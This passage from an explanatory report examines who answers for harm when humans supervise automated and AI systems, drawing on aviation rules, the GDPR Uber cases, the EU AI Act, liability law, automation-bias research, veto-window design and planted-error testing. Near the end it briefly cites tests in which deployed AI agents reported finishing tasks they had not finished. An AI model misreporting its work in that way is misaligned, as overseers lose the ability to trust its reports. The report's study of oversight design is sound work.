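| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Time to take over | Much less than a driver | Yes, on the company behind the system |

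### The pilot's final authority

The US regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. The courts that blamed pilots relied on that phrase, but the regulation also gives the pilot the power to break any flight rule in the same part of the code, as far as needed to deal with an emergency that requires immediate action. The pilot must send the regulator a written report afterwards only if asked.

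The law therefore protects a pilot who ignores an air traffic instruction in order to avoid a collision. Marta's contract protects her much less, because it makes her responsible for every cut and gives her no right to suspend the software or extend the deadline.

But legal authority does not give pilots information or a working override. The 737 Max pilots flew for foreign airlines under the same principle, and they had final authority over an aircraft whose maker had not told them enough about MCAS. The crew at Nagoya also had final authority, but could not override the autopilot by pushing on the controls. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to make the pilot's authority usable. Other aviation rules cover design, but autopilot certification does not cover the handover to the crew.

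### "Solely automated" decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. The rule gives companies a reason to add a human, because a decision that a human helped to make is not solely automated.

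Official guidance on the GDPR, quoted by Crootof and colleagues, tries to close this loophole. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A Dutch case tested how much this protects people in practice. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them, and the drivers asked to see how it had reached its decisions.

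Uber replied that humans had made the decisions, since its software flagged possible fraud and two employees in its risk team had to agree before an account was closed. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that an Amsterdam court accepted this as human intervention in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal judges held that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". They had no examples or figures for cases where the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

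The appeal court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court explains. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the four drivers won the right to more information about the decisions. The court also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding everything, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

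The first court accepted as proof a procedure in which two people had to agree, while the appeal court wanted evidence that those people had made a difference. Under the appeal court's approach, a veto window would be a weak defence, because Uber could produce only a log of "not vetoed" entries.

Regulators need a way to tell whether a reviewer has any influence, but how often she disagrees with the machine is a poor test. Green notes that several guidance documents treat constant agreement as a sign that a decision is solely automated. But a reviewer of an accurate system should usually agree with it, and one whose employer needs to show some disagreement may start overruling correct decisions. Planting errors and checking whether she catches them would be a more reliable test.

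Having a human take the last step may not exempt a decision from the EU's rule on automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A European bank therefore could not escape the rule by having an employee pass on a refusal that depended on the score. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed worked in the US, which has no equivalent general rule.

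Uber has since faced a much larger penalty for other account closures. In August 2026 the French regulator CNIL announced in *Automated decisions* (2026) that its Dutch counterpart had fined the company €824,990,000 for suspending drivers over suspected fraud and for suspending or permanently removing drivers with low ratings, all without human involvement. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber disputes part of the finding, saying in a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals.

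In both cases, the law held Uber responsible, not its reviewers. The GDPR protects the person affected by a decision and helps the supervisor only as a side effect. An employer that wants a reviewer's work to count as human involvement must give her the authority to change decisions and the time to look at them, but Article 22 gives her no right to demand either.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the company that develops an AI system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Articles 14 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. Marta's software could be in the last group.

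Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate to the circumstances, the supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

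These requirements cover most of the five questions about a supervisor. Marta's cancel button would probably satisfy the requirement that she be able to reverse an output. But she cannot interpret a circuit number in ten seconds, so the provider that designed the alert or the company that set the deadline would have trouble showing that she could oversee the system effectively. The Act does not specify how much time a supervisor must have, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether ten seconds is enough.

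Article 14 also does not generally say what should happen if the supervisor stays silent. A company could comply under execute-unless-vetoed if the veto was usable. The rule for remote identification systems, such as facial recognition, is stricter. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate. This is hold-unless-approved with two approvals. Uber's risk team also needed two people to agree, but the Amsterdam appeal judges still found their review symbolic.

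Chiodo and colleagues argue that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements for human oversight that may not achieve what lawmakers want. They say lawmakers should consider more carefully how each arrangement works when assigning responsibility, to avoid making scapegoats of the humans. The AI Act does not make Marta a scapegoat directly, since fines for breaching these duties fall on providers and deployers. It also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, which would help her if she complained about the ten seconds.

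To show that it has complied with Article 26, the company will want records that Marta was competent, trained and authorised. After an accident, it could use the same records against her, to argue that she had no excuse. To defend herself, she would need evidence of what the alert showed and how long she had, and the company holds that evidence.

None of this applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products such as machinery. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

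### When the manufacturer has to pay

The AI Act does not give victims a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault and AI in 2022, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Victims therefore depend on national law and on the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into their own law by 9 December 2026. The new directive covers products placed on the market after that date.

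The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data, even if nobody was careless. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. Victims usually have to prove the defect, but a court can presume one if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a breach of it might therefore help a victim win.

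The most important provision for supervisors is that a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defect in the electricity software caused the man's death, the software's manufacturer could not pay his family less because Marta failed to cancel the cut. The 1985 directive that this one replaces had the same rule, but it was unclear whether that directive covered software. The manufacturer may still try to recover part of the money from others under national law.

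A manufacturer might argue instead that its software was not defective, because the instructions told customers to have a human check each cut. Whether that argument succeeded would depend partly on how the manufacturer could reasonably expect customers to use the software. If by default it gave supervisors a circuit number and ten seconds to veto a cut, the manufacturer could hardly have expected them to check anything. The dispute would then rightly be about the design of the veto window.

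The directive would not help the family if the software worked properly but the electricity company had loaded an old register. The fault would then be in how the company used the software, and the family would have to rely on national negligence law. Compensation can also be lower if the victim was partly at fault, so a driver who is hurt while neglecting to supervise his own car has less protection than the pedestrian he hits. The directive does not cover income lost through a wrongful account closure. It does stop manufacturers from limiting their liability to victims by contract. One complaint in *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article on US law, is that such limits help to distance AI companies from the harm they cause and make plaintiffs less likely to recover anything.

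### The driver who may stop watching

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person at the wheel. If the government authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. The user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives, so they would not be prosecuted if it ran a red light by itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car behaves. Under a 2018 law, if the car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

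The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and must be fit to drive. The car can also issue a "transition demand" for them to take over, which must give them enough time to respond. If they have not taken control when the time runs out, they lose their immunity, but the car must still be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. This is better than Marta's veto window, because the designers have to plan for the human's silence, and the dangerous action does not go ahead by default.

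The immunity is not yet available to ordinary drivers. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of self-driving services from spring 2026 and aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The protection also depends on the car not needing a supervisor. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A Tesla driver using Autopilot has to keep watching, so he would still legally be the driver and could be prosecuted for what the car did. A test operator such as Vasquez could be prosecuted too, because her job was to watch the car and step in.

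## Does making supervisors answerable improve supervision?

The UK can excuse a user-in-charge because the car has to drive safely without supervision. Uber's test car in Tempe needed Vasquez to supervise it, and a rule excusing operators like her might have given them less reason to watch the road. The treatment of the operators in Elish's cases could be defended on the same grounds, since blaming one supervisor may make many others more careful, even if it is harsh on the person blamed.

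### The case for naming a person

Many companies have not decided who answers for their AI systems. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, describes a survey in which researchers at the Wharton business school asked who should be responsible if a company's chatbot made a serious mistake. About a quarter of respondents chose the employee who had deployed it, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the risk department. Roughly a tenth chose the vendor, and another tenth did not know. One of the researchers said senior executives most often replied that they had never thought about it.

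Knowing who is responsible matters while a failure is still going on. At one large American retailer, a badly written instruction led a chatbot to send more than 18,000 customers false messages about refunds and cancelled orders in under six hours. An employee who knew it was her job to switch off the chatbot might have stopped it much sooner. The software company Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and UK in 2025 and found that a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

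Naming a responsible person also makes it harder to blame the machine. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises the consultancy's study of more than 1,200 managers. Managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. Accountability for errors also fell by 9 percentage points for individuals and rose by 8 for the AI. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers changed how they described the AI, not whether the managers had to answer for anything. But it suggests that people check less when they can think of the machine as a colleague with its own responsibilities.

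The most ambitious argument is that making supervisors answerable will improve the system itself. A surgeon who will have to explain a death can refuse to operate with faulty equipment. If every candidate for Marta's job knew that she would answer for wrong cuts, they might all ask how anyone could check a circuit in ten seconds, and the electricity company would have to allow more time or leave the post empty. This works only if candidates know about the ten-second limit before they take the job and can afford to turn it down.

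Experts who disagree about how to manage AI agents mostly share the aim of keeping people accountable. *Agentic AI at Scale*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that 69% of a panel assembled by the magazine and BCG agreed that holding such systems accountable for their decisions requires new management approaches, while 25% disagreed. The dissenters warned that "AI exceptionalism" could distract from holding people and organisations to account, and said that companies could adapt their existing methods. The vote was about management methods, so it does not show how many panellists would name one person as responsible for each decision.

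The argument is strongest when the named person runs the system. One software executive quoted in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". She holds that the executive who approved the agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they could really make. Another executive wants a named owner for every important use of AI, and ITPro adds that the owner must have the authority to change or suspend it. In Marta's case, that would mean naming the manager who chose her ten seconds rather than Marta herself.

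### What accountability does to attention

Psychologists began testing accountability as a remedy for automation bias in the 1990s. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured the bias in *Automation*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students fly simulated missions in which they tracked a target and responded to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the researchers had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

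In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then made students accountable for their work on this kind of task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. Students who were accountable for other parts of the task did not benefit in the same way. An employer who judges supervisors on how quickly they clear alerts may therefore get faster work but no more checking.

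Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed the wider research on accountability in 1999, also concluded that it makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. Their audience should be well informed, want accuracy, and care about how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out. They should also not know what the audience wants to hear, because otherwise they tend to say it. A supervisor does know this if she expects her manager to ask about every cancellation and never about the times she did nothing.

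The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested airline pilots in a simulator where the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), also reported this benefit for people who felt accountable.

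One explanation is that pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. Another is that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot more accountable might achieve nothing. The study of pilots can't separate these explanations, because the researchers compared the pilots' feelings only after the flights. Under either explanation, organisations may not change behaviour by adding a line to a job description.

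People can also accept responsibility without paying attention. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on self-driving cars in which people generally said they accepted responsibility for the car. But the more they trusted it, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, noted that most research on accountability had studied people dealing with other people, and that it was unclear how far its findings apply to automation. The students and pilots described here also worked with simple aids. An AI agent that produces long, persuasive explanations may be harder to check, however accountable its supervisor feels.

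### What effort cannot change

Accountability can make a supervisor look at more alerts, but it doesn't give her more time or information. With ten seconds for each alert, the hospital group's network analyst saw 30% of the 20 wrong isolations and stopped 1.2. If fear of blame raised the share she saw to 60%, she would stop 2.4. If she had thirty minutes and understood 70% of what she saw, the same improvement of 30 percentage points, from 65% to 95%, would raise the number she stopped from 9.1 to 13.3. The extra vigilance would then stop 4.2 more errors instead of 1.2, more than three times as many.

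Making supervisors answerable improves supervision least where organisations are most likely to blame them unfairly. Marta could read every alert on every shift and still let the same cuts through, because each alert shows only a circuit number. Punishing her after a death would teach her successor that whoever holds the job risks the same, and the successor might respond by quitting or cancelling cuts at random.

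Lost skill also limits what accountability can achieve. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examines an organisation that had automated part of its knowledge work, and warns that workers who remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand cannot respond when the automation fails. Threatening them with blame does not restore the skill. Regular practice might, but the employer has to pay for it.

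### Fear and error reports

Fear of blame can also stop supervisors from sharing information that would prevent the next accident. Suppose the analyst realises the next morning that she let through one of the wrong isolations caused by a pharmacy's nightly backup. If she reported it, an engineer could fix the fault. But nobody else knows what she noticed, so she may keep quiet if she expects a reprimand.

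Aviation has tried to solve this problem with a "just culture". A 2014 EU regulation defines this as a culture in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions that are in keeping with their experience and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In the US, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it accounts of their own mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect people who reported, and reports from its controllers rose sharply.

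More reports do not prove that there were fewer accidents, and reports help only if somebody acts on them. After the near miss at Davis-Besse, an engineer warned his company that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody passed such instructions on to Three Mile Island. Still, an organisation that hears about mistakes can choose to fix their causes.

Just culture still allows people to be blamed. Owen would be protected if he was still puzzling over a flat number when the half hour ran out, but probably not if he had been looking at his phone. The hard cases lie in between, such as a supervisor who skimmed a list because forty notices had arrived at once. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written a book on just culture, argues that it matters a great deal who draws the line between honest error and negligence. An employer that draws it after an accident has an interest in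 finding the supervisor negligent. The employer also can't promise that a prosecutor will agree with its judgment.

Radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and scans, already worry about being sued. In one survey of breast imaging specialists, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Some hospitals also store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer can later see which warning the radiologist dismissed.

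### Jurors and doctors who overrule the AI

A supervisor who wants to avoid blame will consider how a jury would treat each choice if it went wrong. Researchers have used mock jurors to test this for doctors' choices.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed checks such as a comprehension test. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about the dose of a drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. *How Following Medical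 Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study in 2023 and analysed answers from 1,202 Americans.

| Dose the doctor gave | Did the AI recommend it? | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

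Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. In 2020, agreement gained doctors 1.2 points whichever dose they gave, more than the 0.7 points they gained by giving the standard dose. So a doctor who rejected unusual advice and kept to standard care did not make herself safer. In 2023, agreement gained doctors only 0.4 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but differences in the two studies' questions and recruitment could also explain some of the drop.

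Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The doctors rated a colleague who accepted standard AI advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. Experts therefore seem to share some of the lay jurors' preference for following the AI, at least when it recommends what most doctors would do.

The studies of radiologists found a larger penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people accounts of lawsuits in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the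 AI had found it.

The radiologist made the same mistake in all three versions. Participants had some reason to judge the third more harshly, since a warning should prompt a second look. But how much a warning should count depends on how often the AI is wrong, which most people do not know. When the AI had also missed the bleed and the researchers told participants how often its all-clear results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that once they learn otherwise, they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it.

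The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. In the test case, the AI flagged a scan but the radiologist missed the bleed, and doctors gave a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleed worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Of 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result is probably good practice, because it gives the doctor an independent view. But the experiment didn't measure whether reading twice catches more bleeds, and a hospital could adopt the procedure simply because it looks careful.

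An analyst who vetoes an isolation is in much the same position as a radiologist who dismisses a warning. If she is wrong and an attack spreads, the log will record that she overruled a correct recommendation. If she stays silent and the software is wrong, she at least agreed with the system. These results suggest that a supervisor who wants to avoid blame should veto less. But experiments on manual mode by Arnestad and colleagues suggest that she will still be blamed more for staying silent than someone who had no veto button. Nobody seems to have compared vetoing, staying silent and having no veto button in a single experiment.

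Fear of blame can also make supervisors intervene too often. Suppose Owen is unsure whether a circuit serves someone on a ventilator. A death would be traced to him, while the harm from cancelling would be spread over thousands of customers who might never hear his name. He would have good reason to cancel at the slightest doubt, and if every supervisor did the same, the network might overload. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, describes a similar problem in medicine. Radiologists who dare not disagree with the AI send patients for scans and tests they may not need, which makes health care more expensive for everyone.

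In both situations the supervisor chooses the mistake that people are less likely to blame her for, which may not be the less harmful one. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) extends the point to hospitals that introduce AI tools and developers who create them, since liability is likely to influence their behaviour too.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Economists and legal scholars use a test that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which places the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take the precaution, because it costs less than paying for the accidents. The American judge Learned Hand had expressed a related idea in a 1947 formula, under which someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose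 burden B is smaller than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss L, or B < P × L.

Suppose the electricity company's old register causes wrong cuts that do £100,000 of harm in an average year, with injuries and deaths valued in money as courts do when they award compensation. Three parties could reduce this harm.

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Net saving |
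|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Checks every address against the current register | £10,000 | £70,000 | £60,000 |
| Electricity company | Copies the current register into the software every night | £5,000 | £90,000 | £85,000 |
| Software developer | Adds a warning when the register is out of date | £2,000 | £50,000 | £48,000 |

The developer's warning costs least but would prevent only half the harm, because some companies would ignore it. The company's nightly update saves the most, so under the test the company bears the cost. Marta is not in the table because spending money on her attention would not prevent a wrong cut. If the law made her pay, the company would save £5,000 a year by not updating the register, and she could never afford the damages.

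After the company has fixed its register, £10,000 of harm remains. Owen's checks would prevent £7,000 of that and cost £10,000, so on these figures they are no longer worth making. The developer's warning might still be worthwhile if it caught half of the remaining errors on nights when the update failed. But if a wrong cut were twice as harmful as assumed, Owen's checks would prevent £14,000 of harm and the company should keep them. The result depends heavily on the value placed on a life, and on estimates that the company is best placed to make but has a reason to distort.

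Often more than one party should take care, and making the company liable does not free Owen from all responsibility. He can prevent his own lapse more easily than anyone else, since putting down his phone takes almost no effort, and a company that pays for wrong cuts has a strong reason to discipline him for it. Vasquez could have prevented her lapse by leaving her phone in her bag, but Uber was better placed to guard against lapses across all its operators. When a fault recurs across many customers, the developer can usually prevent it most easily, because it can correct the software once for all of them. The retailer with the chatbot could have capped the number of messages sent in an hour, which required knowing its own customers.

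The test is meant to prevent future harm, so it can put the cost on a party that did nothing wrong. It also depends on facts that jurors rarely have. If an AI's warnings are nearly always right, the radiologist is the obvious person to prevent a missed bleed, because he can recheck a flagged scan in a few minutes. If twenty healthy patients get a warning for every one with a bleed, he has to recheck twenty-one scans to catch one bleed, and it may be cheaper for the developer to reduce the false alarms.

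## How can responsibility be matched to control?

Calabresi's test decides who should pay for accidents. Engineers who study how people and machines share control use another rule, about what an organisation can fairly ask of one person. Under this rule, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Authority means what a person is permitted to do, and ability includes the skill, time and tools to do it.

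Marta's job breaks both parts of the rule. Her authority exceeds her ability because she is allowed to cancel cuts that she has no way to judge, and her contract makes her responsible for all of them. Giving her more authority, such as permission to suspend the software for an evening, would not help her spot a wrong address.

The company can match responsibility to control by giving Marta more control or by moving the responsibility to people who already have control. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues point out in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (2024) that people's ability to control an automated system depends heavily on how others design it, so the company cannot treat her lack of control as fixed. They also describe an "unsafe valley" between cars that need the driver's full attention and cars that mostly do not, and place Tesla's Autopilot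 in it. A system in this valley works well enough for people to stop watching but not well enough to do without them. Its owner may do better to automate less, or to automate more and stop relying on a supervisor, than to tell the supervisor to concentrate.

### Choosing what silence does

A company that uses a veto window should choose the default whose mistakes are easier to undo. When software cuts power to prevent an overload, a mistaken cut on most streets ends when someone restores the power, whereas an overload could black out the whole city. So the software can reasonably cut the power there unless a person vetoes it. On a circuit that serves someone on a ventilator, a mistaken cut could kill, so the software should wait for a person's approval and choose another circuit to cut in the meantime.

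This works only if the company sorts the circuits correctly. Software using an old register would have put circuit 14 among the ordinary streets and applied the wrong default. The company needs an independent check on the sorting, such as asking the health service each week for the addresses of ventilator patients.

Companies can also make mistakes easier to undo. If the hospital group's engineers could reconnect a wrongly isolated computer in two minutes instead of two hours, each error the analyst missed would do less harm. A telephone number that reaches those engineers at night might protect a pharmacy better than a longer veto window.

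The advice to choose the mistake that is easier to undo is based on reasoning rather than experimental evidence. Experiments with pilots and drone operators compared requiring their approval with letting them veto an action, but did not vary how easily a mistake could be undone.

### Setting the length of the window

A company could time its own supervisors instead of adopting a number that no study supports, as US autopilot guidance apparently did. The electricity company, for example, could give its supervisors realistic notices, some of them wrong, and measure how long they take to catch the errors. It should exclude the times of those who missed the errors, since clicking without looking takes very little time.

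Suppose half of the supervisors who catch an error do so within four minutes, and 95% within eleven. A four-minute window would be too short for half of them. If the network takes another minute to act on a cancellation, the window should be at least twelve minutes. If three notices arrive together and each takes the supervisor eleven minutes, the last one needs a 34-minute window. The software could start each notice's window only after the supervisor has finished the previous one, or send the extra notices to a colleague.

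If the network can't tolerate a twelve-minute delay, a veto is the wrong safeguard for these cuts. Researchers have often timed drivers in simulators taking over from automated cars, but those times are a poor guide to how long it takes to check a list of addresses, so each company would have to run its own trial.

### When nobody answers

An automated system can have a fallback, other than going ahead or doing nothing, that is safe enough whether or not anyone responds. UK law expects this of self-driving cars. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, approved in December 2021, stops the car if the driver ignores its requests to take over. The electricity company could ask factories to reduce their use, under contracts signed in advance, before it cuts off any homes. The hospital group's software could block a suspect computer's internet connection but leave it connected to the prescription records.

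Matching responsibility to control means accepting that the machine sometimes takes control without a human's permission. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute the common claim that the human must have final authority. They say it depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities and authority is tied to responsibility. A driver who has fainted, for example, cannot use final authority.

Some systems have no safe fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash, and a missile battery that holds its fire during a real attack lets the missile through. Carmakers test their stopping manoeuvres before approval, but a power company cannot use those tests to decide which loads it can safely shed. The people who choose the fallback should be responsible for it, since by definition the supervisor played no part in it.

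### Planting errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing overseers with planted errors, which they call "canaries". Airport security already does this with X-ray machines that add an image of a weapon to a harmless bag and record whether the screener notices. An overseer who misses a canary could be given a break, a different task or more training.

Suppose the hospital group plants 50 wrong isolations among its 10,000 alerts in a year, and sets the software not to carry them out if the analyst misses them. If she catches 35, her detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The group could not get this figure from the 20 real errors, because it may never hear about some of those she misses.

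Planting errors also changes the job, because the analyst meets 70 wrong alerts a year instead of 20. This may make her more watchful, which would be good for patients, but she might catch fewer errors if the testing stopped. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. Supervisors might learn to recognise the planted alerts and still miss the real errors.

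The results would make it harder to blame the supervisor unfairly. If the group knows that its analyst catches 6% of errors, it can't claim after an accident that it was relying on her. A company might prefer not to find out, which is a reason for regulators to require the test. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed that planted errors can reveal poor checking, but it did not test whether acting on the results improves checking. Mitchell and colleagues offer their measures as proposals and say that more work is needed on how best to use this kind of monitoring.

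### A log that could defend a supervisor

A few more entries in Owen's log would help to show whether his silence about circuit 22 meant agreement, doubt or absence.

| Entry | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Notice arrived at 18:00 with three others | Whether Owen had time for it |
| Viewing | Notice opened at 18:04, address list at 18:06 | Whether he saw it |
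| Response | "Cannot tell" pressed at 18:20 | Whether his silence meant agreement |
| Design | Thirty minutes, execute-unless-vetoed, chosen by the head of operations on 3 March | Whose decision turned silence into a power cut |
| Last test | Supervisors caught 31 of 50 planted errors | Whether the company knew how well the window worked |

The "seen" entry is weak evidence that Owen paid attention, since he could open a notice without taking it in. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs to check, such as whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation, which would leave evidence of independent judgement. These measures would increase surveillance of Owen, so the company should limit how managers can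 use the records and let him see his own.

A longer log is not always better. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating AI agents answered a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, and a user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read them all. The log should also record what the system did rather than what it reported doing. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

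The "design" entry matters most for blame, because it puts the manager's name beside Owen's. Gaube and colleagues have a form on which an organisation writes down who can stop an AI system, when they should step in and whom they report to. A company could add who chose the default and the length of the window. The researchers tried the form on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The form can therefore expose a badly designed arrangement, but these trials don't show that it prevents accidents or changes who gets blamed.

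### A fair chance

Better records help Marta only if someone has to take them into account. One way to ensure this is to presume that the supervisor was not at fault unless her employer shows that an attentive person, with the same alert and the same time, could have prevented the harm. The employer holds the logs, so it should have to produce them. The presumption would protect Marta but not Vasquez, or Owen if he was looking at his phone. The UK's immunity for users of self-driving cars would help none of them, because all three had to supervise.

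Passi and Singh's recommendations, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, would give supervisors some of what they need beforehand. Organisations that use AI agents should decide who can halt an agent, cancel its access to other systems or order it to redo its work. They should treat oversight as part of the job and provide time, training and staff for it, instead of adding it to a full workload. Before adopting an agent, they should insist on access to the logs of any incident and the right to an independent assessment. The organisation would hold these rights against the seller, and Marta would need similar rights against the organisation. Passi and Singh based their advice on fieldwork and interviews and do not report testing it.

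Sometimes nobody can work out whose contribution caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in workers who had breathed the fibres at several firms. In 2006 judges made each employer pay according to its share of the worker's exposure, even though that employer might not have caused the disease. On this approach, the electricity company and the software developer would pay according to how much risk each had added, and Marta's share would be close to zero. Victims, however, lose part of their compensation if one of the firms has gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months, so that victims could claim the full amount from any one employer.

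### Authorising a class of actions in advance

A longer window doesn't help when delay benefits the attacker, as in the hospital network. Flemisch and colleagues note that machines' speed advantage is greatest when everything happens in cyberspace. The main alternative to a token veto is pre-delegation, in which people authorise a class of actions beforehand and are accountable for the rules, without claiming to review each action.

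Baum and colleagues describe a detailed version of this, which they call anticipatory oversight. Before an AI agent starts work, the person delegating to it sets out four kinds of instruction. For the hospital group, they might read as follows.

- **Purpose:** stop attacks from spreading without interrupting treatment.
- **Limits:** isolate office computers at once, but never a machine that controls a ventilator or a drug pump.
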